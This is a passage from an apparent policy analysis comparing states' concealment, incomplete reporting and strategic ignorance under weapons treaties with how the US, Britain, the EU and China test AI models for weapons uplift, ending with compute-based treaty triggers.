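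A diplomat close to the IAEA thought higher officials had probably known about the laser work, because it involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment, and because South Korea had tried to deceive the agency before, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*. At least two official reports about the plutonium experiment were false. In May 1982, South Korea listed a small fuel assembly as still inside a research reactor, although scientists had already removed it and begun dissolving it. The next year, it reported that the assembly had been discarded and never irradiated. The science ministry later said the second report contained an error, according to Kerr's *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*. A South Korean official told Kerr that the government had no records of the experiment and that the scientists involved had died or left the country.

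South Korea's later conduct also counts against it. In December 1999, the IAEA began consulting the government about the plutonium particles, but South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium experiment. It refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser center in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but would not let them take environmental samples, and it still said that the laser program had used no nuclear material. An embassy official told Kerr that South Korea had not been obliged to allow the earlier visits because it had not yet ratified the protocol.

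From 1999 on, the plutonium case met the first two conditions for strategic ignorance. The particles gave the government specific grounds for suspicion, and because it owned the laboratory, it could have investigated with reasonable effort. If officials knew nothing and avoided asking because they feared the answer, the case met the third condition as well. But they may have known all along and lied, or they may have asked and received false answers from the scientists. The public record does not show which of these happened, and the answer may differ from one experiment to another.

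South Korea's duty to report under its safeguards agreement did not depend on what ministers knew, so the IAEA could record the country's failures without settling that question. The IAEA's Board called the failures a matter of serious concern. It also noted that the quantities of nuclear material were not significant, that nothing suggested the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was now cooperating. The Board did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance, a finding that would have obliged it to report the country to the UN Security Council.

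*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (Goldschmidt, 2009) argues that South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and that politics strongly influenced the Board's decision. South Korea was taking part in talks on North Korea's nuclear program, and the Board had not yet made a formal finding against Iran, whose violations were much more serious. Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, nevertheless saw no grounds for concluding that South Korea had a policy of concealment. South Korean diplomats had lobbied hard, claiming that the government had not known. It is hard to tell how much this helped them, because South Korea had also itself reported the laser work.

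In 2005, the IAEA reported that Egypt had failed to declare uranium, thorium and several experiments, some of them as recent as 2003. Egypt said its obligations had been unclear, especially for small amounts used in research. Some of its scientists had openly published their work, so Egypt was claiming ignorance of the rules rather than of the research. Goldschmidt considers this a weak excuse, but the Board again made no finding of non-compliance.

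### Saudi Arabia and the Small Quantities Protocols

South Korea and Egypt failed to report what their safeguards agreements required. Other states have been able to report almost nothing without breaking any rule, because their agreements include a Small Quantities Protocol, which is for states with little or no nuclear material.

The original version, from 1974, excuses a state from most reporting and all inspections, according to *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The exemption lasts as long as the state keeps its nuclear material below set limits and puts none into a nuclear facility.

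The state does not have to submit an initial list of its material, so the IAEA cannot check whether the state qualifies for the exemption and must rely on it to say when it no longer does. This is quite close to the finding-triggered duties in the hypothetical AI treaty. If a government counted its uranium carefully, it might find that it had exceeded the limit and would then have to accept full reporting and inspections, which it could avoid by never counting.

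The IAEA's Board recognized the weakness in September 2005 and adopted a revised text that restores the initial report and the right to inspect. States that have a nuclear facility, or have decided to build one, can no longer get a protocol. But the Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one. Saudi Arabia had won approval for its protocol in June 2005, and the original text took effect there in 2009.

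The Saudi government later announced plans for nuclear power and built a small research reactor in Riyadh. A 2023 analysis by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that the protocol had long ceased to suit the kingdom's activities and stated intentions. No public evidence shows that Saudi Arabia exceeded the limits, and the government presumably knew roughly what material it had. The IAEA did not know, but it had agreed to this arrangement, so the Saudi case is best classed as thin reporting that the rules allowed.

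Saudi Arabia announced in September 2023 that it had decided to give up the protocol. The IAEA had been asking it to do so for years, but it agreed only when it was about to lose the exemption anyway. Al Arabiya's *Saudi Arabia says it plans tougher IAEA checks on its nuclear activities* (2023) notes that putting nuclear material into the new reactor would have ended the exemption. Saudi Arabia later told the IAEA's General Conference that it had submitted the formal request in July 2024. The IAEA's *Agreement between the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2024) confirms that the protocol ended on December 31, 2024.

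The IAEA has put pressure on the states that still use the original protocol text by refusing to draw its annual conclusion about their nuclear material. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), it can no longer draw one because it has neither these states' initial reports nor the right to check them. In a separate announcement, the IAEA put the number of such states at 15 in 2024. The number had fallen to 11 by the end of 2025, according to an Arabic-language report by Sada El-Balad. The refusal may have contributed to this, but the IAEA had already been pressing these states to change their protocols.

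Saudi Arabia must now report and accept inspections under its full safeguards agreement, but it still has no Additional Protocol. In July 2026, it reached a deal with the United States that would let it enrich uranium and build reactors with American technology. *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the deal does not require the protocol. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency would instead receive "very, very similar" powers over enrichment and other sensitive activities. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether inspectors could make short-notice visits to places Saudi Arabia has not declared. In South Korea, the IAEA had to ask permission to visit the laser center because the government had not declared any nuclear work there.

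### The late American chemical declarations

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the most sensitive information often belongs to companies. Each party must tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) which plants make or use certain chemicals above set amounts, and OPCW inspectors can then visit them. The first industry declarations were due in May 1997. The United States declared its stockpile of chemical weapons on time but did not file its full industry declaration until the spring of 2000, about three years late.

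The American government needed a new law before it could order companies to hand over the data. Congress did not pass one until October 1998, and the Commerce Department then took until the end of 1999 to issue the regulations.

The evidence that the government was protecting its chemical companies is weak. The industry's main trade association had helped negotiators work out how inspections could protect trade secrets, and it lobbied hard for the Senate to approve the treaty. Countries outside the convention faced restrictions on the chemical trade, and the association estimated that staying out could cost American companies up to $600 million a year in sales. The strongest opposition came from senators who distrusted arms control. Congress then attached the law to a bill on Iran missile sanctions, which President Bill Clinton vetoed in June 1998.

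Companies still gained from the delay. American plants had no routine inspections for three years, because those inspections depend on declarations, while inspectors were already visiting plants in Europe and Japan. The OPCW had no automatic penalty for a late declaration, so the United States faced little beyond complaints from other countries.

The limits on inspections in American law are more closely tied to industry, but they protect other interests too. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 allows the president to refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The convention gives states no such right in a challenge inspection, which another party can demand at short notice. The Senate also approved the treaty on the condition that samples collected in the United States would not go to foreign laboratories, which helps protect both companies' formulas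 and military secrets. The provision most clearly written for companies lets them seek compensation from the government if an inspector leaks their confidential information.

During the three years of delay, the government knew its chemical industry in general terms but lacked many of the plant-by-plant figures that the treaty required. Like a state that leaves its testing institute without biologists, it could have given itself the power to find out. But the two cases differ, because there is little sign that anyone delayed the law to avoid learning what the plants made. The government openly breached the deadline for its declaration, mainly because of domestic politics. It later limited inspections deliberately, and at least one of those limits goes further than the treaty permits.

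### What Syria left out

Syria concealed chemical weapons from the same organization. It joined the convention in September 2013, under threat of American military strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, production plants and other sites, and international teams removed or destroyed them.

In 2014 the OPCW set up a team to investigate gaps in Syria's declaration. Syria then amended the declaration more than a dozen times, adding omitted facilities and activities, including a plant that had made the toxin ricin. Inspectors also found traces of chemical warfare agents that Syria's explanations did not account for. In April 2017, long after the declared stockpile had left the country, a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was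 responsible, which Syria denied. If they were right, Syria had failed to declare chemicals that it had either kept from its old stockpile or made since.

Low-level officials may have known little about the chemical weapons program, and Syria may have lost some records during its civil war. But the government had used sarin, so it knew that it had sarin. It also had a clear motive to leave things out of its declaration, since it had to let inspectors oversee the destruction of everything it declared and could keep whatever it successfully hid.

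Syria's declaration was still incomplete after more than ten years of inspections and amendments. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities promised to cooperate. In 2025, OPCW inspectors began visiting suspected sites that the old government had never declared.

### Biological forms that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so a state faces even less risk when it leaves something out. Since 1987, its parties have exchanged annual forms known as confidence-building measures, which now cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, biodefense programs, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons programs. The parties agreed to the exchange at a conference, and the treaty does not mention it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*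 describes the exchange as voluntary and notes that the convention has no standing verification system.

The same article cites a 2025 report by the treaty's small support unit, according to which 113 states submitted forms. That is about 60% of the convention's nearly 190 parties, up from fewer than half in most years before 2020. But 74 of the 113 let only other governments read their forms, so the public can read forms from just 39 states, or roughly a fifth of the parties.

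A form can also contain almost no information, because a state with nothing to report on a subject, or nothing new since the previous year, can tick a box on the cover sheet. This sensibly saves work for a small country with one public health laboratory. But the same tick could come from a government that surveyed every laboratory in the country, one that asked nobody, or one that was hiding a weapons program. The Soviet Union took part in the exchange from the start while secretly running the largest biological weapons program in history.

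It is hard to tell why a form is blank or missing. Filing is voluntary, and many states probably lack the staff to compile the forms. Some may really not know what their universities and companies are doing. A few could be avoiding the question, but the number of forms is not enough to tell.

An American case is clearer because journalists found out what was missing. On September 4, 2001, Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad reported in the New York Times article *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* that the United States had left several secret biodefense projects out of its annual forms. In one, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. In another, the Pentagon built a small germ factory in the Nevada desert with equipment bought on the open market, and produced a harmless substitute for anthrax there.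 In a third, the Pentagon planned to recreate a strain of anthrax genetically modified by Russian scientists, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it.

The agencies knew about their own projects, though the officials who compiled the forms may not have. Officials maintained that the work was defensive and therefore legal, but government lawyers disagreed about the bomblet because the convention bans weapons designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes. Even if all three projects were legal, leaving out the two already under way was concealment, because the forms also cover defensive research. The secrecy was understandable, because a full description might have taught other countries to build a germ factory or exposed weaknesses in American defenses.

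The disclosure did not lead to any checking of the forms. In July 2001, weeks before the article appeared, the United States had rejected a draft agreement that would have introduced mandatory declarations and visits, arguing that it would endanger national security and companies' secrets. According to the article, the wish to protect secret projects like these was one significant reason for the rejection. The United States has since published its annual forms, which makes omissions easier for outsiders to notice, but nobody inspects what the forms describe. In 2022, states set up a new working group on strengthening the convention. By its seventh meeting, in December 2025, it had produced draft reports recommending another group, on compliance and verification.

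Some people hope that software can partly make up for thin reporting. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) suggests more modestly that AI could help a government find inconsistencies in its own reports before it files them. This would catch careless mistakes but do little about a consistent report that leaves something out. The Georgetown article also warns that an AI system trained on public forms would mostly scrutinize the minority of states that publish them. If this embarrassed those states, others would have more reason to keep their forms restricted.

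### How the cases compare

| Case | Who knew | Best classification |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's experiments | The scientists; it is unclear which officials did | Unsettled: concealment by officials, strategic ignorance, or officials deceived by scientists |
| Saudi Arabia's protocol | Probably the government | Thin reporting that the rules allowed |
| American chemical plants, 1997–2000 | The companies; the government in part | An open breach of a deadline |
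| Syria's chemical weapons | The government | Concealment |
| Secret American biodefense projects | The agencies that ran them | Concealment of work that officials considered legal |
| Blank or missing biological forms | Varies by state | Mostly thin reporting that the rules allowed, with some possible ignorance or concealment |

None of these is a clear case of strategic ignorance by a government. Governments may rarely practice it in this field, or it may leave less evidence than concealment does, in which case it is underrepresented in the historical record.

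Another, more basic reason is that people who separate plutonium or fill a bomb with sarin do so deliberately, so they know they have done it. A government can keep ministers from hearing about such work, but someone in the country will usually know.

### Weighing uranium and measuring a model

In declarations under the older treaties, states mostly report information that someone in the country already has. With AI, it is quite possible that nobody knows whether a model provides uplift until somebody tests it. Engineers can train a model without learning whether it would help a novice build a virus, and they may not have intended it to have that ability.

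This limits what an AI treaty could gain by copying South Korea's Additional Protocol. The wider declaration revealed the laser experiments because 14 scientists could say what they had done. If a treaty required a government to declare every model that provides uplift, a government that had run no tests could honestly declare none. Requiring disclosure of all existing test results would produce more information, since developers usually run some tests before they release a model. But unless the treaty also required testing, this rule would discourage it, just as mandatory disclosure can discourage sellers from testing their products.

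Nuclear work also leaves physical traces, which can remain after the equipment is dismantled. Inspectors in Seoul found particles from an experiment done 15 years earlier with less than a gram of plutonium, and laboratory analysis later established that the experiment could not have taken place after 1982. A model's ability to help with a weapon leaves no such trace in a data center. If someone uses the model in an attack, its records may show what it told the attacker, but not whether the attacker would have failed without it.

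Even when inspectors have full access, uplift is harder to measure than uranium. The IAEA verified 133 kilograms of metal left over from South Korea's production in the 1980s, and a second team with good scales would have got nearly the same figure. Two competent teams testing the same model can get very different results, as happened with GPT-4 Turbo on the buffer overflow tests. Checking a reported trial might also mean repeating months of work, while an inspector can reweigh metal in a day.

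The contrast has exceptions. South Korea had dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal they had made. A state with an original Small Quantities Protocol might not know exactly what its hospitals and universities store. But it could find out by sending people to look, whereas a government has to design an experiment to learn about uplift.

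The IAEA's refusal to draw conclusions about some states is easier to apply to AI. When a state's tests were too weak to support a negative finding, a treaty body could report that it had reached no conclusion. Other governments would then be less likely to be reassured by light testing. The IAEA can do this easily because anyone can see which version of the protocol a state has, but an AI body would have to judge the quality of each test, which is much harder.

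Unlike a dismantled laboratory, a model can be tested again years later if its developer keeps an exact copy. Inspectors who doubted a negative finding from 2026 could run a stronger test on the same model in 2030. A positive result would show that the model had given uplift after all, provided they used only the tools and methods available in 2026. If they used newer ones, the government could reply that nobody could have found the uplift at the time.

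## How governments test their own countries' AI models today

No weapons-assistance ban exists, so no government has yet had to defend an old negative finding to foreign inspectors. Governments therefore have only part of the incentive to test lightly. A positive finding today triggers no treaty duties, and officials who dislike a result can usually choose not to act on it. In the earlier formula, C shrinks to whatever burden the government chooses to bear, while H, the harm at home, stays the same. Governments should be more willing to test now than they would be under a ban.

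Current practice can still show whether governments test their national champions' models less strictly, which dangers they leave out, and how much outsiders could learn about a test's quality.

### Voluntary testing in the United States

The main civilian tester in the United States is a small center in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

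On May 5, 2026, the center announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* cites a spokesperson as saying that both are ongoing. All five companies take part voluntarily.

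According to NIST, developers frequently give the center versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. This is evidence against strategic ignorance, because a government that wanted to find no weapons uplift would have little reason to test those versions. But the center has not published the length or scope of most of its 40 evaluations, so some may have been brief.

The Commerce Department soon became less open about the agreements. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that by May 11 the link to the department's announcement led to an error page, and later to the center's site. This is weak evidence of any further change, since a department can delete a page without ending an agreement.

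On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies a larger role. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license.

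An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that Trump rejected that draft after raising concerns that it would stifle innovation, and that the venture capitalist David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. The interests of American companies directly reduced the time available for testing. Thirty days may be enough to run a set of hacking tasks, but it would have been too short for the Hong trial.

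Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House finished the framework in August, by the order's deadline. The White House did not publish it. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reports that the administration had not identified the models likely to qualify or explained when testing would begin. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft, and the White House accepted their request to keep running certain comparison tests during development without government interference. Five Democratic senators asked on August 3 who would make the decisions and whether independent experts would take part. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

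PYMNTS's *White House Tests AI Hackers, Skips Open Models* reports, citing Reuters, that officials told companies at a meeting that the framework also leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a serious gap, because testing before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. The exclusion would suit a government that feared bad news about American open models, but it would also suit one that saw no need for special access to something it could soon download. It doesn't prevent an agency from testing an open model after its release.

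Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons fall outside the framework too, but the US center works on at least one of them. In 2026, the company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, developed in partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. The models generally answered about 50% of the dual-use questions correctly, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. Models usually answered even the questions they had classified as potentially dangerous.

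DualChem has the usual limits of a question set. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry as the subject, which officials would have had little reason to do if they wanted to avoid learning about chemical weapons uplift.

### What the US center publishes about Chinese and American models

The center has published detailed criticism of Chinese models. In September 2025, it reported in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that DeepSeek's models were behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The next spring, it estimated in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* that a newer model was about eight months behind the frontier. That estimate combined results in cybersecurity, coding, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, so it measured general ability, not weapons uplift.

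Less has been published about American models. In late 2024, the center and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which included biology and hacking tasks. No comparable public report devoted to an American model appears to have followed, although the center went on to complete dozens of evaluations. The DeepSeek reports included American models for comparison, and DeepSeek's models performed worse.

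This difference fits the idea that governments protect their national champions. It also served a commercial purpose that politicians valued. In a letter to the White House, US senator Budd (2026) praised the center for publicly showing how Chinese models compared with American ones and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". But the difference also has an ordinary explanation. The center did not need permission to download DeepSeek's models, whereas American companies lend it unreleased products containing trade secrets and might stop if it published its findings.

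The center stopped publishing reports in June 2026. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. The Journal's sources expected the center to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing, so the pause may have been partly due to a dispute over who was in charge.

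The pause also covered reports on foreign companies. A government concerned only with its own companies' reputations would have let the center keep publishing unflattering reports about DeepSeek. The center had not resumed publishing by November, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

### When Washington restricted American models

The best evidence against strategic ignorance is what the American government did in the spring and summer of 2026. In April, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview model from the public because of its ability to find flaws in software. The Trump administration had spent its first year removing Biden-era safety rules, but now began to consider a formal role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes the change as a response to Mythos and to rival models that were catching up. The May testing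 agreements and the June order followed.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The White House had already been able to preview what GPT-5.6 could do. OpenAI complied, although its CEO, Sam Altman, told employees that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

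These decisions hurt companies that the government wants to succeed. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models. Washington accepted that risk even though no treaty required it to. A government determined not to find anything would be unlikely to do that.

The two cases are limited evidence, however. Altman hoped to release GPT-5.6 more widely after a couple of weeks, so the limited release did OpenAI only modest harm. Anthropic was a poor example of a national champion, because the Pentagon had declared it a "supply chain risk" in February after a dispute over military uses. According to the Brennan Center, the Commerce Department's concern about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 apparently began with a tip from another company, not with the government's own tests.

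Anthropic had publicly described what Mythos could do, so no official could credibly claim in June to be unaware that such models were dangerous. A source told Axios that the government intervened over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. Both cases also concerned hacking, where a capable model is useful to the government's own defenders and spies. They show that Washington will act on a danger it already knows about, but they provide less evidence about whether it would pay for a long biology trial that might reveal an unknown danger.

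### Britain and other countries' companies

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the government's science department and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Most of the models it tests come from American companies. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because it is based in London, though the American company Alphabet owns it. If the institute found weapons uplift, most of the lost sales would be those of foreign companies.

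If concern for national champions discourages testing, Britain can be expected to test more thoroughly and publish more than the United States, and the available evidence suggests that it does. The US center receives $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, although nearly all the leading Western developers are American. The institute covers biological and chemical misuse as well as cyberattacks, and publishes results on all three.

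Some of those results are unwelcome. In December 2025, the institute reported that novices with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recovering a virus as novices who had only the internet. Writing a procedure is easier than carrying it out, but the institute had still published evidence of uplift on a weapons-related task. It presented the result as a general finding about AI models, which informed the public without singling out one company's product.

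Two countries are too few to establish the cause, though. Britain made AI safety a national specialty in 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on the subject, and its institute gains influence by publishing. The institute also has its own reasons to avoid offending developers, because it has no legal right to test their models and needs them to keep granting access, and because the British government wants them to invest in the country.

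In September 2026, American officials reportedly asked laboratories to let US agencies test new models before the British institute did. This could reduce q, the chance in the earlier formula that foreigners would reveal something Washington preferred to keep quiet. But a government would also ask to go first if it wanted the information urgently or feared that a foreign tester might leak it. The request is hard to reconcile with a simple wish not to know.

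### The European Union's powers and the lobbying for Mistral

The EU is the only one of the four with a law that makes developers test for weapons risks. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", reduce the dangers they find and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks. Developers that follow it send detailed reports to the European Commission, but the public sees summaries at most.

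Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not yet clear how thoroughly the Commission will test models. Most of the companies affected are American, so a positive finding would usually cost Europe little in lost sales, though it could start a trade dispute with the United States.

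European governments were less enthusiastic when the rules threatened their own companies. In November 2023, late in the negotiations over the act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the large models on which developers build other products. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. France hoped that Mistral, a Paris company founded that spring, would compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, was advising Mistral. Germany had similar but smaller hopes for Aleph Alpha. The final act kept binding rules but limited the heaviest duties to the most capable models, which it identifies mainly by the computing power used to train them.

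This lobbying is good evidence that governments will weaken safety rules to help a national champion, but not strong evidence that they did so to avoid learning something. France said it worried that a young company would struggle with compliance costs that larger rivals could easily afford. Mistral's models were then well behind the best American ones, so France had little reason to suspect that they would give weapons uplift. The first condition for strategic ignorance, a specific suspicion, was therefore missing.

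But the episode shows that a government can protect a company before anyone designs a test. Under a weapons-assistance ban, France might not need to run a weak test on Mistral's models if it had already negotiated a definition that excluded them. Other parties would see the exemption in the text and could object to it, whereas they couldn't object to weaknesses in a secret test.

### What China tests and publishes

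China requires companies to assess many chatbots and register them with regulators before offering them to the public. These checks mainly cover political content, discrimination, privacy and other unlawful output, and do not amount to a program for measuring weapons uplift. A government framework from September 2025 warns that AI could spread knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but it is guidance for developers and sets no test that a model must pass.

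The most useful public evidence comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025, it published tests of Chinese and foreign models that used a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. It reported that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. It could not rule out that most of the models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks, and it called for more detailed assessment.

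That result contradicts a simple version of the theory, because a state-backed laboratory published an inconclusive and somewhat worrying finding that covered its own country's models. But no company had to withdraw a model, and the report did not put Chinese companies at a disadvantage, since most of the models were in the same position.

Chinese companies have published less. Through 2025, the technical reports for major Chinese models usually gave detailed scores for mathematics and coding but little or nothing on biological or chemical weapons. Outsiders do not know whether the developers or the Chinese security services run such tests privately.

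Many leading Chinese models are open, so foreign institutes can test them, as the US center tested DeepSeek's, and China gains less from staying silent. A finding of weapons uplift could still discourage foreign customers, and the government could not retrieve copies already in circulation to stop the harm. Under a ban, China might therefore have more reason than the United States to fear such a finding and be less able to prevent it.

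| | Who tests | Access for the government | Weapons risks covered | What outsiders see | Main cost of a positive finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developers, the US center, the NSA and other agencies | Voluntary | Cyberattacks in the August framework; the center also works on chemistry | Very little since June 2026 | Delays for American companies and an advantage for Chinese rivals |
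| Britain | Developers and the AI Security Institute | Voluntary | Cyber, biological and chemical | Regular reports, some without naming models | Friction with foreign companies and with Washington |
| European Union | Developers; the Commission can test | Compulsory | Cyber, biological, chemical and nuclear | Summaries at most | Mostly borne by American companies, but possibly by Mistral |
| China | Developers and state-backed laboratories | Compulsory for content checks | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical, in published research | Some research, but little from companies | Fewer foreign users for Chinese models |

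### Weighing the explanations

A government that publishes little may still be testing thoroughly. The clearest case is the United States, where officials told the center to stop publishing but apparently expected it to keep testing. Secrecy about what the government knows is therefore the best explanation for the silence since June. The order put an intelligence agency in charge of deciding which models are dangerous, and publishing its methods could help attackers. The earlier calculation also suggested that a state with a strong interest in defense would rather test well in secret than test badly. Washington has not told treaty partners that its companies' models are safe, so its secrecy is not concealment in the full sense.

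But secrecy makes the other explanations harder to test, because outsiders cannot tell whether the classified process involves months of skilled work or a few automated tasks.

A shortage of testers probably explains much of what secrecy doesn't. The US center lost one director after four days in April and his successor a few months later, and it still had no permanent leader in November. CISA has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some private evaluators now get days instead of weeks with a model before its release, and that many must share a single connection with strict limits on use. One evaluation company wanted to build a harder hacking test from unpublished software flaws, but these can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each, and at those prices the US center's annual budget would buy 100 to 200 of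 them.

The shortage would count as strategic ignorance if officials kept the center small because they feared what a larger one would find. No public evidence shows that they did. OpenAI, which might be expected to prefer a weak tester, has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. Cuts at CISA affected the whole agency, and the administration has also cut many agencies that have nothing to do with AI.

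Real concern best explains the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. A government can be alarmed by models that can hack and still keep what it learns about them secret and lack the staff to study biological weapons properly.

Strategic ignorance has the least direct support. The United States probably meets the first two conditions for biological weapons, since officials were already worried about misuse and the country could afford much larger trials. But evidence of motive is missing, because no public report describes an official who rejected a test because of what it might find. The short access period comes closest to such evidence, but Trump reportedly objected to delaying companies, and a long review delays them whatever it finds.

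Two former officials told AP that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration will alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the center more money and attention. It would be concealment if political staff suppressed a finished report, and strategic ignorance if scientists began to choose easier tests because they expected trouble over a bad result.

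A ban on weapons assistance would make the results of US tests matter more, but it would not require the US government to change how it tests. Developers already give access voluntarily, the standards are secret, and the review is short. An administration that wanted the tests to find no weapons uplift could keep all three practices and justify them with the reasons the government gives today.

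## Treaty duties that apply whatever the tests find

Secret standards and a short review help a government only if a clean result spares it a duty. Under the simple hypothetical treaty it does, because restriction, notification and inspection are required only after a positive finding. Drafters could remove that reward by starting the duties when a measurable input, such as the computing power a company uses to train a model, exceeds a set level, or by presuming that every model above a certain size is dangerous until it passes an adequate test.

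### Duties that begin with an input

Some duties under the Chemical Weapons Convention already depend on the quantity of a chemical. For most of the weapons precursors on Schedule 2, a state must declare any plant that makes, processes or uses more than one tonne a year. One of these is thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and can also be made into mustard gas. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, the threshold is 30 tonnes. These duties apply even if nobody suspects the plant of anything, so a government cannot avoid them by failing to ask what the owner intends.

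The nearest equivalent for AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU's AI Act draws its line at 10²⁵ FLOP. For many language models, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

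Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens comes to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is just under the threshold, but using 20 trillion tokens raises the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over it.

A developer can also estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, their average utilization and the length of the run. At the chip speed and 50% utilization that the Commission uses in one of its examples, 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in a little over three weeks. Companies have to reserve that much hardware in advance, so they know before they start roughly how much compute a model will take.

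The Commission accepts an error of 30% in the estimate, so a developer could in good faith report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after using 1.17 × 10²⁵. An estimate with that margin is still far more precise than a measurement of uplift. In the Hong trial, the upper end of the confidence interval was about 11 times the lower end.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on pausing AI development, gives a different reason for using compute as the main trigger: evaluations cannot cover every risk an advanced system might pose. That argument holds even if a government tests in good faith.

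### What happens above the EU's line

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood in July 2026, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

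The duties to evaluate, reduce risks and report serious incidents then apply to every model in the class. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* also requires developers to protect their models from theft and to attack them to find weaknesses. A company must therefore test its models even if it suspects nothing. The Commission's AI Office began checking compliance in late August 2026, when it sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some of the questions were about independent external evaluations.

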